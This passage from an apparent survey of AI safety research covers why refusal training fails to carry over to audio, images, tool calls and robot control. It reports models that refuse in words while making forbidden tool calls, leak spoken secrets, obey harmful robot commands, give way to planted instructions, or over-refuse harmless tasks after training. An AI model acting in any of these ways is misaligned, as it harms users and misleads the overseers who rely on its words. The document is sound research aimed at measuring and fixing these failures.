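Gemini 3 Pro usually recognized a child's voice and usually responded well when the prompt said that the speaker was a child, but it adjusted its response to a child's voice less than half the time. The gap was wider for Qwen3-Omni, which identified 90.0% of the children's voices but took account of only 0.5% of them. More text about child safety would probably do little for Gemini 3 Pro, because it already responds well when the speaker's age is given in text. It needs training examples in which the sound of a voice changes the correct answer.

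Anger is different, because writing "the speaker is angry" into a request about a sharp knife raised Gemini 3 Pro's share of appropriate responses only to 32.0%. Other language models did much better with the same written information, so training on text examples of how to calm an angry person might help. Perception was also part of the problem, since Gemini 3 Pro often failed to identify the anger.

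These figures may overstate how well the models perform, because every test of this sort began with a reminder that a real user wouldn't give: that the speaker, the delivery and the background could matter. Most of the speech was synthetic, but that seems to have made little difference. When people recorded some of the same scripts, average results changed by no more than 3.2 points. However, those recordings didn't include children's voices or slurred speech.

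### Turning text into speech and pictures

Text-to-speech conversion does for audio what machine translation does for a new language. A developer already has written requests and refusals, and can make spoken versions in four steps:

1. Remove or rewrite requests that would sound unnatural aloud.
2. Generate recordings in a range of voices and accents, some with background noise.
3. Transcribe the recordings automatically and discard those that don't match the text.
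4. Pair each recording with the original refusal.

Converting text to speech is safer than translating it in one important way, because the words stay the same. *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of conversion to build a test. On the first attempt, 98.4% of the clean recordings matched their text, and the rest matched after corrections.

Generating images and videos was harder. Only 80.6% of the images and 73.5% of the videos passed the first check, which compared them with the intended harmful content. The most common fault was a missing object. If a picture lacks the bomb it was meant to show, for example, training on it could teach a model to refuse questions about a harmless scene.

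Conversion can still underrepresent some speakers. Wang and colleagues discarded recordings if an automatic transcriber got more than 5% of the words wrong. This removed 9.2% of the clips in African English and 6.8% of those in Indian English, compared with 1.4% to 5.3% across the varieties of Chinese. Training data filtered the same way would contain less speech in the accents that speech systems already handle poorly.

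Like translation, conversion adds no new types of harm to the training data. A written request for help with fraud becomes a spoken one. Conversion won't teach a model to notice a child's voice unless the developer generates the same question in a child's voice and an adult's and writes a different answer for each. Wang and colleagues built many of their test items this way, and the method could also produce training data. The data would be synthetic but would still contain information that text lacks.

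Pan and colleagues tested how models respond to several kinds of input together. They made 24 versions of each of 972 harmful requests, moving the harmful content into pictures, video or sound. They also asked the models to describe each input, and counted an answer only if the description showed that the model had understood the input. The table gives average unsafe response rates for four of the 11 models.

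| Model | One kind of input | Two kinds | Sound, text and a picture or video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3% | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.8% | 19.8% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 11.2% | 21.5% | 24.2% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 17.6% | 47.3% | 60.2% |

In the last column, the sound and the picture repeat the same harmful content, so the model doesn't need to combine harmless parts as it does in the rooftop example. The model had also understood the input. These failures therefore look more like mismatched generalization than a failure to reason. But they are not inevitable, since the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro rose by only four points. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was about as safe as Gemini 2.5 Pro with one kind of input but much less safe with three.

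Pan and colleagues also tried safety training with two text-only datasets and two image-text datasets. They found that each covered too few of the possible combinations. When they converted the data into more forms, the same amount of data worked less well as the combinations became more complex. Conversion can therefore fill in missing kinds of input, but developers may need many more examples for complex combinations.

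### Causes other than missing data

REGAP, Yang and colleagues' method for bringing image and text vectors closer together, uses no safety data. While the projector is being trained on captions, REGAP adds a penalty for the average squared distance between the two sets of vectors. A scaling factor keeps the penalty about as large as the caption loss, so that the penalty doesn't outweigh it.

REGAP lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's average unsafe rate over seven tests from 50.4% to 44.8%. The language model alone, given only text, averaged 12.4%, so REGAP closed about 15% of the gap. The effect varied greatly between tests. The rate fell from 68.3% to 52.0% on harmful prompts with ordinary web photographs, but only from 59.0% to 58.8% on pictures of written instructions. Two other models improved more, one of them by 24.3 points, although Yang and colleagues could test that model on fewer kinds of attack.

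Combining REGAP with an image encoder built to resist manipulation lowered LLaVA's average to 33.5%, still well above the text-only rate. Yang and colleagues measured distance at the model's input, but two sets of vectors can be close there without the model processing them the same way. A better way of joining them might therefore lower the average further.

Later fine-tuning is a serious alternative to data scarcity as an explanation for safety gaps in audio models. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) started with three models that gave unsafe answers to between 0.2% and 7.7% of harmful spoken requests. They attribute these low rates to safety training in text. They then fine-tuned the models on harmless recordings of questions and answers.

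In the worst case, the unsafe rate of Kimi-Audio rose from 4.6% to 87.1% in a run that used the riskiest quarter of the recordings. With a random quarter, the rate was only 5.4%, and the highest rate from random selection in any of the three models was about 33%. On a second set of harmful requests, the run with the riskiest quarter raised the rate only from 14.2% to 26.3%. The results also rose and fell irregularly with the amount of data, so the direction is more reliable than any single figure.

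The encoders stayed frozen throughout, so they encoded audio as well as before. The loss of safety came from the language model, where the internal signal for refusal weakened. A written instruction to refuse harmful requests brought the unsafe rate back close to zero on the main test. The models evidently could still refuse, so a shortage of spoken safety examples can't be the whole reason they stopped refusing.

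Whether speech or text did more harm depended on the model. Roh and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with written transcripts of the same recordings. In one model, the transcripts lowered the unsafe rate from 7.7% to 2.1%, while the recordings raised it to 20.2%. In another, the rate rose from 0.2% to 16.4% with transcripts and to 9.4% with recordings. A developer who adds speech to a safe model can't assume that a written test will reveal the damage or that the sound caused it.

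### Carrying over to a new kind of input

A more direct test of carry-over is to leave one kind of input out of safety training and see how the model handles it. Zhu and colleagues did this with OmniGuard, a filter that judges whether text, images, video or audio are safe and explains its verdict. The full training set has more than 210,000 examples. They trained four versions, each without one kind of input. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of harmful items a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

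| Kind of input | In the training data | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 88.1 | 84.7 |
| Images | 78.3 | 76.8 |
| Video | 78.9 | 76.6 |
| Audio | 64.6 | 65.1 |

Leaving out a kind of input lowered scores by at most 3.4 points. The paper's printed averages, 81.8 and 79.4, omit audio. Including it lowers them to about 77.5 and 75.8 and shrinks the loss from 2.4 points to about 1.7.

The audio result needs some care because one of the two audio tests is a text benchmark read aloud by a synthetic voice, so a filter trained on text had already seen very similar material. That test also accounts for the slightly higher audio score when audio was left out of training. The version trained without text did worse on the spoken benchmark even though its training included audio. For requests whose harm is in the words, written examples seem useful even when a developer already has recordings.

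OmniGuard was built from Qwen2.5-Omni, which already accepted all four kinds of input, so it didn't need training to process images or sound. As a filter, it also only has to recognize harm, which is easier than responding well to it. In Wang and colleagues' tests, for example, Gemini 3 Flash recognized 98.0% of the account numbers and other secrets in clean English speech, then leaked 88.8% of them. A developer could put a filter such as OmniGuard in front of a chatbot to block many harmful pictures and recordings, but that wouldn't improve the chatbot's own responses, such as what it says to a child with a drill.

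### Which risks text can cover

The choice of training data depends mainly on where a listener or reader would find the harm.

| Where the harm is | Data to try first |
|---|---|
| In a written question next to a picture | Text |
| In the words of a spoken request | Text, with some of it converted to speech |
| In secrets that a user reads aloud | Text examples converted to speech |
| In the picture, with a neutral question | Text, then image-text pairs for what it misses |
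| In the combination of a harmless picture and a harmless question | Image-text pairs, including similar pairs that are safe |
| In the speaker's voice or the background | Recordings of the same words in situations that call for different answers |

The recommendation for secrets is the least certain, because Wang and colleagues measured the leaks but didn't train a model to prevent them.

Developers might be able to do more with text to train models on dangerous combinations of scene and question. Most refusal data trains models to respond to openly harmful requests. A developer could instead write short descriptions of scenes, attach harmless-sounding questions and vary the scenes so that only some of the pairs are dangerous. The same remark about falling would need a different answer if the scene were "a person on a high rooftop" than if it were "a person at an indoor skydiving centre".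 This would take much less work than finding a picture for every pair, and it would address the weakness that small models showed when Hu and colleagues replaced the pictures with descriptions.

Safety training on text probably wouldn't be enough for voices. Gemini 3 Pro can already respond appropriately when a prompt states that a child is speaking, and it can usually recognize a child's voice. It learned the right response from text, but only training on audio can teach it to respond that way when the prompt doesn't identify the speaker as a child.

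## Safety training and tool calls

Tools add a new kind of output to a model, whereas images and speech add new kinds of input. A harmful request to an agent can be a plain English sentence of the kind that refusal data covers well, but the model may still act on it because that data may not include tool calls.

### Words and actions are separate outputs

To let a model use tools, a developer gives it a list describing each tool and the inputs that tool needs. In each turn, the model can write a message, issue a tool call or do both. A separate program runs the calls and returns the results to the model. It runs them regardless of the message, so a written refusal does not cancel a call.

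Suppose a user asks a drug company's assistant for the medical histories of everyone in a clinical trial. The model might reply that it has to protect patients' data but issue the call `query_clinical_data(dataset="patient_records")` in the same turn. The program would then fetch the records even though the user sees a refusal.

The same model produces text replies and tool calls, so training on one could well affect the other. But if the refusal data contains no tool calls, nothing in it directly makes the model less likely to make a tool call such as a database query.

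Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, measured how often the two outputs conflict. In February 2026 they gave six leading models mock tools in six regulated fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. Each field had two legitimate scenarios and seven harmful ones, five of which used a published technique for getting round refusals. With variations in the instructions, wording and monitoring, the tests produced 17,420 usable data points.

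The table covers the harmful scenarios. The safety instructions told the model to check before every tool call that the action was authorized, and to explain why it couldn't comply if a request seemed to break privacy rules.

| Model | No forbidden call, neutral instructions | No forbidden call, safety instructions | Refused in words but made the call, safety instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 1% |
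| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 7% |

Even with safety instructions, models refused in words but still made the forbidden call in 219 of about 4,500 runs. These runs were a small part of the problem. DeepSeek made a forbidden call in 62% of its runs with safety instructions, and in most of those it didn't refuse. But a refusal could be a very poor sign of what the model had done. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs where it refused in words.

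The tools were mock-ups that returned all their data to anyone who asked, and in most of the fields any call to a tool with sensitive data counted as forbidden. Cartagena and Teixeira looked for refusals only in the final message, after the calls had finished. A model that fetched the records, saw what they were and declined to pass them on would therefore count as refusing in words but acting anyway. In a real company, fetching the records might still break the law, but it is less serious than handing them over.

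Timing can't explain every case. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested seven small open models with a tool that fetches a web page. Of the calls that followed harmful requests, 33.6% came with a refusal in the same turn, before the model had seen the page.

Cartagena and Teixeira hypothesize that models choose words and tool calls through partly separate internal processes, and that safety training has mostly shaped the words. The separation can't be complete, because in their tests a paragraph of safety instructions raised the share of GPT-5.2's runs without a forbidden call from 31% to 73%. They didn't give the models the same requests without tools, so their figures don't measure how much less safe the models are with tools.

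### The same request with and without tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They wrote 2,304 prompts in finance, healthcare, education and law, arranged in matched triplets. Each contained a chat request without tools, a similar request with tools, and a version with tools that put more pressure on the model. Half the triplets were harmful, which gave 384 harmful triplets for each of five open models.

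A call counted as unsafe if it broke any of 20 fixed rules. One rule forbade setting the option that includes protected health information, and another forbade leaving out a required approval number. The rules falsely flagged only 1.4–3.4% of the runs with harmless requests.

The main measure is conditioned divergence, which starts from the harmful requests a model refused in chat:

$$\text{conditioned divergence} = \frac{\text{requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools}}{\text{all harmful requests refused in chat}}$$

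Alibaba's Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat. When it had tools, it made an unsafe call for about 150 of those, so its conditioned divergence was 52%. The table gives the results for prompts without the added pressure.

| Model | Refused in chat | Made an unsafe call with tools | Conditioned divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 35% | 29% |
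| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 29% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 17% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% |

Some refusal carried over to tool calls. Llama made unsafe calls for 23% of the requests it had refused in chat and, as inferred from the table, about 48% of the rest. For Qwen, the rates were 52% and about 62%, so its refusals in chat were a weak predictor of what it would do with tools.

Conditioned divergence counts only changes for the worse, so it is not the same as a safety gap. A request that the model answered in chat but didn't act on with tools doesn't lower it. Mistral failed to refuse 56% of the harmful requests in chat but made unsafe calls for only 35% of them with tools. By this comparison, Mistral, Gemma and Command R were no less safe with tools than without. The comparison is rough because a reply can fail to refuse without being harmful, and a model may make no call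 because it is bad at using tools. Command R, for example, called a tool for only 40% of the harmless requests.

The wording of the requests also changed. The tool-use prompts named particular tools and the chat prompts didn't mention any, which could have caused some of the divergence.

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) separated these changes in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* by keeping each harmful request the same and adding one element of the tool setting at a time. The table shows how often four of their eight models refused.

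| Model | Chat | Agent-style instructions, no tools | Tools available, told to reply in prose | Told to make the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 94% | 94% | 87% | 78% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 100% | 98% | 89% | 79% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 97% | 81% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 96% | 55% | 10% |

Instructions that described the model as an agent made little difference. Making the tools available lowered refusals in all eight models, even when the prompt told the model to reply in prose. A direct instruction to make the call lowered them further. The four models refused almost equally often in chat, so a developer who tested only chat would not have known that Llama was much more dangerous with tools than Gemma.

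Part of the difference may come from the scoring, since another model judged the chat replies, while a program checked for harmful calls when tools were available. Extended reasoning was also switched off where possible, and models may behave differently with it on.

A text-only control isn't always informative. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) told two older open models that they could transfer at most $1,000 at a time and must not split larger sums. Without tools, Llama 3.1 70B never advised breaking the rule. With a transfer tool, it broke or tried to break the rule in up to 85% of runs, depending on the type of prompt. But the model couldn't transfer money without the tool, so the study compares its advice with its actions. The requests were also ordinary business tasks. Splitting $2,000 into two transfers is a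 failure to follow a rule, and training on examples of refusing to help criminals might not correct it.

### The internal refusal signal

Gupta and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. They used chat prompts to find each model's refusal direction, the average difference in internal activity between harmful and harmless requests. The refusal signal is a single number that measures how far a prompt's activity extends along this direction.

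In four of the five models, the signal was significantly weaker when tools were available. Its strength also predicted whether a model would make an unsafe call. In pairs of prompts where only one led to an unsafe call, that prompt had the weaker signal 76–86% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% expected by chance.

To test whether the weaker signal caused the unsafe calls, Gupta and colleagues restored it to the level it had for the matching chat prompt. In four of the models, this prevented fewer than half of the unsafe calls.

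| Model | Unsafe calls prevented | Because the model made no call | Because it made a safe call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 90% | 87% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 34% | 29% | 6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 15% | 9% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13% | 9% | 3% |

Most of the improvement came because the models stopped using tools. Of the calls they still made, 80–96% were unsafe. This makes sense if the signal mainly affects whether a model acts. To make a query safe, the model has to change its details, for example by asking for a summary of side effects instead of the patients' records. A single number that rises with the harmfulness of the request probably can't supply those details.

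Strengthening the signal to the highest setting that still gave coherent output reduced Qwen's rate of unsafe calls from 54% to 24%, but it also reduced the model's use of tools for harmless requests from 66% to 48%. The signal may reflect more than refusal, since removing it made Qwen refuse more harmful chat requests, 94% instead of 78%.

Rodríguez and colleagues found that models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones when tools were available. A measure of harm that they derived from chat also worked fairly well on prompts with tools. But with tools available, a request had to register as considerably more harmful before the model refused it. This suggests that the models detect the harm but fail to act on it.

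This pattern also appears without tools. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), further training on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers, weakened refusal in all 21 runs with seven chat models. Compliance with harmful requests rose by a median of 22 points, although harmfulness could still be read from the models' internal activity. The same internal pattern could therefore come from safety data that never included tools or from later training that taught the model to complete tasks. Rodríguez and colleagues say their results can't identify which stage of training is responsible.

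### Refusal training without any tool calls

Nawal and colleagues ran the most direct test of proxy-domain training for agents. They trained seven open models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, to refuse in plain text and then checked whether the models also made fewer harmful tool calls.

Each model had one tool, which fetched a web page from a given address. The test used 296 requests to open a relevant page and do something harmful with its content. For comparison, the team also asked the models to summarize the same pages. Before the extra training, the models opened the page for 95–100% of the harmless requests and 8–90% of the harmful ones.

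The training set had only 160 examples. It paired each of 80 other harmful requests with one of eight short refusals, and 80 harmless requests with helpful answers from GPT-4o. None contained a tool call or a description of a tool. The table gives the share of requests for which each model opened the page.

| Model | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | Harmless, before | Harmless, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
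| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.3% | 50.7% | 100.0% | 99.0% |
| Hermes 3 8B | 84.5% | 29.7% | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 89.9% | 28.4% | 100.0% | 95.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.2% | 28.0% | 100.0% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.6% | 99.0% | 99.3% | 100.0% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.8% | 0.0% | 95.3% | 0.0% |

Harmful tool calls fell by 19.6 points in Llama 3.1 8B, 54.8 in Hermes and 61.5 in Mistral Nemo, while the models still made nearly all their harmless calls. The training refusals contained no tool calls, so something the models learned from text must have carried over to their actions.

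The other four runs were inconclusive. Llama 3.2 3B stopped making about a fifth of its harmless calls, Granite and Mistral 7B stopped using the tool, and Qwen got stuck repeating the marks that open a tool call. Nawal and colleagues used the same training settings for every model and ran each only once. Better settings might have made some of these runs succeed, and one of the successful runs might have failed if repeated.

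Such training could teach a model never to call a tool, because all 160 examples, including the harmless ones, ended in text. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports a similar failure in a small agent. About 16% of the agent's training examples began without a tool call. Before training, it called a tool for each of 400 simple requests that needed one, but afterwards it answered 374 of them without a call.

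Nawal and colleagues did not train a version on only the harmless examples, which would have shown how much the training discouraged tool use in general. The results on harmless requests partly make up for this, because a model that had only learned to avoid tools should also have stopped summarizing pages. But summarizing a page is a very easy case, and a model that does it reliably might still hesitate over a legitimate request to make a payment or delete a file.

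The two largest successes may also be a poor guide to models that already refuse well in chat. Hermes and Mistral Nemo had the highest rates of harmful calls at the start, perhaps because they had received little safety training. If so, the 80 refusals gave them basic training they lacked. The smaller effect in Llama 3.1 8B, which still opened the page for half the harmful requests after this training, may be a better guide for a developer whose model has already been trained on many text refusals.

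Fetching a page changes nothing in the outside world, so the experiment didn't test whether refusals carry over to sending money or deleting data. The results after training also cover only the calls, not the answers, and a model can decline to open the page but still give a harmful answer from memory. Before the extra training, Mistral 7B did this in 64.5% of the cases where it made no call.

Anthropic has found that safety training in chat can carry over to agents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report that training Claude on examples of itself giving users ethical advice greatly reduced its misconduct in tests with tools.

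### When the tool call is in Igbo

A developer may have to deal with a new language and tools at the same time. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested ten models on web-page requests in seven languages. On average, 46.9% of harmful requests led to a tool call in English, compared with 67.4% in the other languages.

Claude Haiku 4.5 opened the page for 21.3% of the harmful requests in English and 77.4% in Igbo. In the four commercial models tested, the rate of tool calls rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo for harmful requests but stayed near 95% for harmless ones, so the increase wasn't just a general rise in tool use. Poor translation doesn't seem to explain it either, because most of the increase remained when the researchers kept only the Igbo requests that passed their strictest check.

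Large commercial models now rarely give harmful answers to single translated prompts in chat, so these results suggest that the language gap can reappear when the same kind of model has tools. Examples that combine Igbo with tool calls must be even scarcer than Igbo refusals or English agent data. A useful experiment would test whether developers need these combined examples or whether training on both Igbo text and English tool calls is enough.

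### Refusal in robot control

A robot arm is an extreme example of a tool because it can injure people. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave five dangerous instructions to seven recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. One was to put a can, which held compressed air, on a burner. Another was to stab "the thing that's not the bread", which was a baby doll. The table shows how often the models refused in text and in a simulation.

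| What the model had to do | Refused |
|---|---|
| Give a user written instructions | 73% |
| Write a plan, after being told that it controls a robot | 84% |
| Write code that moves the robot, without seeing images | 25% |
| Move the robot's grippers, using camera images | 19% |
| The same, with a list of the objects | 18% |
| Set the angles of the robot's joints, using camera images | 19% |

As in the experiment by Rodríguez and colleagues, telling the model about its role did not make it refuse less. Refusals fell when it had to produce the action itself. Poor object recognition can't be the whole reason, because refusals were just as rare when the model had a list of the objects. With that list, the models never refused the tasks involving the can, a screwdriver in a toaster or a battery in a pot of water. When they had the same list but only had to write a plan, they refused each task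 at least 70% of the time.

Six of the models also had control of a real robot in 864 trials. They refused in 18% of the 612 trials where they could move the grippers and in 41% of the 252 where they could set the joint angles. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused every request for written instructions but never refused in its trials on the real robot.

These totals make the evidence look broader than it is, because they come from only five tasks, each with one wording, and five simulated trials for each combination of model, task and type of control. The change also didn't always go in the same direction. Both Claude models gave written instructions for stabbing the doll every time, but when models controlled the robot, they refused the doll task more often than any other.

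Many failures on the real robot occurred because models often didn't recognize an object, or recognized it without predicting what would happen, and had little to do with refusal. In 174 trials in which a model went ahead with the can, it never mentioned pressure, fire or an explosion. The models had information about these dangers, because they cited them in text. More refusals in the training data might not help a model that doesn't account for the danger when planning a movement. It may need examples in which it has to predict the consequences before acting.

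### Missing data or the tool setting?

Most of these studies measured how models behave with tools but didn't vary the training data, so they can't show that missing data was the cause. Two explanations fit the drop in refusals that Rodríguez and colleagues found in all eight models they tested. The models may have been trained on too few examples of declining to make a tool call. Or having tools may make a model more likely to act even when its safety data is good, perhaps because its developer also trained it on many successfully completed tasks.

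In Gupta and colleagues' tests, safety instructions lowered conditioned divergence from 25% to 3% in Gemma and from 37% to 11% in Llama. This is some evidence that a shortage of data isn't the only cause of the divergence. A few sentences can't teach a model a new skill, so these models must already have been able to withhold an unsafe call. Qwen's rate fell only from 63% to 39%, so missing data may explain more of its divergence.

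The effect of tools on refusals varies widely between models. With tools and an instruction to use them, refusals fell by 84 points in Llama 3.1 8B but by only 16 in Gemma 4 12B. How developers built or trained these models must matter, and the difference could come from safety data for agents, the amount of training on completing tasks, or general ability.

Nawal and colleagues' experiment did vary the data, and it suggests that both explanations are partly right. Training on text refusals removed between 28% and 68% of the harmful calls in the three successful runs, so part of the problem was a general lack of refusal data. The models still opened the page for 28–51% of the harmful requests. Nobody knows whether more text refusals would have removed the rest, or whether the models needed examples with tools.

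Safety training with tools can have lasting effects. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes models trained with DPO, first for safety on tasks with simulated tools and then for helpfulness. The models kept 84% of their safety improvement after the second stage. The experiment doesn't show whether safety training on the same amount of text without tools would have worked as well.

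### Comparing text, tools and both

Nawal and colleagues call for a comparison of text-only, tool-only and joint training at equal budgets. A researcher could start with several copies of a model that uses tools well. One copy would train on 1,000 harmful requests with written refusals and no tools. A second would train on the same requests with tools available, where the correct response is to refuse and make no call. A third, jointly trained copy would get half its examples in each form.

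Every copy should also train on the same harmless conversations and tool calls, so that none learns to avoid tools altogether. One more copy would train only on this harmless material, to show the effect of that material alone. The tests should count harmful calls, harmful written answers and harmless calls, and include tools that weren't in the training data.

If the text-only copy made about as few harmful calls as the tool-only copy, a shortage of agent data would probably not explain the gap, and developers could use the refusals they already have. If the tool-only copy made clearly fewer, that would show that the missing tool examples matter. Joint training might do best overall if the tool-only copy learned not to make harmful calls but still gave harmful answers in text.

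If all three copies still made many harmful calls, the tool setting itself would be a more likely cause, though the researcher would have to try larger amounts of data before ruling out a shortage. In the meantime, a developer could use a separate program to block dangerous calls. Such a program reduced leaks of personal data in all six models that Cartagena and Teixeira tested, although the models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before.

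The results on unfamiliar tools would affect the cost of safety data most. If safety training with a search tool also made a model refuse to make harmful payments, a developer could buy one set of examples for many tools. Otherwise, each new tool would need its own safety data.

"Equal budgets" can also mean equal numbers of examples or equal spending, and the two could favour different kinds of data. At estimated prices for handwritten data, $1,300 buys about 1,000 text conversations but only 170–220 examples of unsafe tool use. Each tool example could therefore help more than a text conversation but still help less per dollar, unless generated agent data such as AgentAlign's makes tool examples much cheaper.

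## Synthetic data as a remedy

Machine translation and text-to-speech conversion reuse existing requests. A model can also write new ones, usually for much less than a person would charge. Training on such data has taught several small agents to refuse most harmful tasks. But in three studies, generated data made models less safe or stopped them from using tools they had. The outcome depends heavily on how developers select the examples and what they mix them with.

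### From a chain of actions to a refusal

Zhang and colleagues built AgentAlign on the observation that harmful activities often follow similar patterns of action. They defined 42 abstract actions, such as searching the web or managing files, and listed 64 kinds of harm. After writing a few chains of actions by hand, they had a model propose two or three chains of one to five actions for each kind of harm. They then removed the chains that made no practical sense, which left 240.

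One chain is searching the web, managing files and creating a post. The model generated it as a pattern for plagiarism, in which someone copies valuable articles, alters them and republishes them without credit. The two requests below, one harmful and one innocent, are invented but follow the paper's method.

1. A program replaces each abstract action with a particular tool, such as Bing for the search. The 86 available tools are simulations, so they return realistic results without affecting anything outside.
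2. A model writes requests that use these tools. If its instructions describe the plagiarism pattern, it might write "Find the three most popular articles on home brewing, save them, reword them and post them as my own." If they ask for legitimate uses of the same tools, it might write "Find this month's home-brewing events in Leeds, save a list and post it on our club's page."
3. A model checks the labels. The events request stays only if a strict review finds no harm in it, and the plagiarism request stays only if its harmful intent is clear. Ambiguous requests drop out of both groups.
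4. Mistral-Large, a model that refuses almost nothing, tries to carry out both requests. If a request lacks a necessary detail, such as where to post, it drops out.
5. Mistral-Large's tool calls for the events request become a training example, along with the simulated results. For the plagiarism request, Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a refusal. If Mistral-Large refuses the harmless request or Claude complies with the harmful one, that request drops out too.

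Since both requests use the same tools, a model trained on them has to learn to judge each request's purpose. The team also generated borderline requests with legitimate aims, such as security testing. The finished set has 18,749 examples, including 4,010 harmless ones from two public datasets.

### What AgentAlign changed

Zhang and colleagues trained three small models on this data and tested them on AgentHarm, a benchmark with 176 harmful tasks and 176 harmless counterparts. On the harmless tasks, models get partial credit for unfinished work.

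| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.0% → 79.5% | 0.0% → 2.8% | 69.1% → 63.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.6% → 85.8% | 0.0% → 5.7% | 53.4% → 64.2% |
| Functionary Small | 52.8% → 88.6% | 0.6% → 12.5% | 45.9% → 53.5% |

Ministral became slightly worse at useful work, while the other two models improved, probably because the thousands of completed tasks in the data gave them practice with tools. When the team left the generated harmless examples out of Qwen's training, its score on harmless tasks fell to about 35%, and it refused more of them. Leaving out the harmful examples instead removed most of the gain in safety.

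Ministral's results are the best evidence that missing data was the problem. Before the training, the model refused 58.2% of the harmful requests in ToolSword, a benchmark in which agents mostly look up information, but none of the tasks in AgentHarm. An instruction to refuse harmful requests raised its AgentHarm refusal rate to only 0.6%, apparently because instructions can't bring out a behaviour that a model has barely learned. After the training, the same instruction raised refusals from 79.5% to 88.6%, though it also made the model refuse 18.2% of the harmless tasks.

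The experiment doesn't show that the examples needed to include tools, because the team didn't train a version on the same requests and refusals without tools. The test also resembles the training data, since both use simulated tools and cover many of the same kinds of harm. When training continued beyond about one pass through the data, the models began to refuse too many harmless requests.

### A trained judge as a filter

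*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes a small model that reads the record of an agent's actions and judges whether the agent behaved safely. The developers generated safe and unsafe records and had GPT-5.4 write the reasoning behind the correct verdicts. They then estimated how much training on each example would help the small model recognize risks, and kept only the best thousand or so.

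They used this judge to filter a separate set of safety data for agents. In each record, an agent faces a harmful request or a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output, and handles it safely while finishing any harmless part of the job. The judge rejected about an eighth of the 32,787 records. The developers trained Qwen3.5-4B on the rest, mixed with 50,000 harmless examples of tool use. AgentDojo and AgentDyn, in the table below, are tests in which agents do everyday work with tools.

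| Training | Harmful tasks refused, AgentHarm | Harmless tasks completed, AgentDojo | Harmless tasks completed, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 28.4% | 77.2% | 49.4% |
| Harmless examples only | 27.8% | 36.1% | 25.0% |
| Harmless and unfiltered safety examples | 62.5% | 38.5% | 6.1% |
| Harmless and filtered safety examples | 75.0% | 42.5% | 6.1% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 77.3% | 53.0% | 22.8% |

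Filtering raised refusals by 12.5 points even though it left less safety data. The judge was useful despite its mistakes. Its 4-billion-parameter version was right 72.4% of the time on the developers' own benchmark, where half the records are safe.

The loss of useful work is severe, and safety data caused only some of it. On AgentDojo, the ordinary tool-use examples caused the loss, and adding safety data slightly improved the result. On AgentDyn, adding safety data cut the share of tasks completed from 25.0% to 6.1%. The developers emphasize that the model can still call functions, and its accuracy on a standard test of that ability rose from 76.0% to 81.1%. A team that relied only on that test and AgentHarm could have released an agent that failed at nearly all of AgentDyn's harmless tasks.

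In the last row of the table, the agent also underwent reinforcement learning in simulated environments, with the judge supplying the safety part of the reward. This recovered some of the lost task performance but weakened the agent's resistance to attacks such as planted instructions. On one security benchmark, attacks succeeded 46.8% of the time after this training, compared with 23.8% before it and 90.4% for the original model.

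### Learning from comparisons

In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) trained agents without safety labels or written refusals. Under their method, MOSAIC, the agent plans, optionally checks the plan for safety, and then either calls a tool or refuses. Refusal is itself a tool, which ends the task and records the reason.

During training, the agent attempts each task four times. GPT-4o compares every pair of attempts and picks the safer and more appropriate one or declares a tie. An attempt earns one point for each win and half a point for each tie, so one that beats two others and ties with the third scores 2.5 out of 3. Reinforcement learning then favours the higher-scoring attempts in each group of four. A judge that only labelled attempts as acceptable or unacceptable would often give all four the same label, and the agent would learn nothing from them.

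| Model | Harmful tasks refused, AgentHarm | Harmless tasks refused, AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% |
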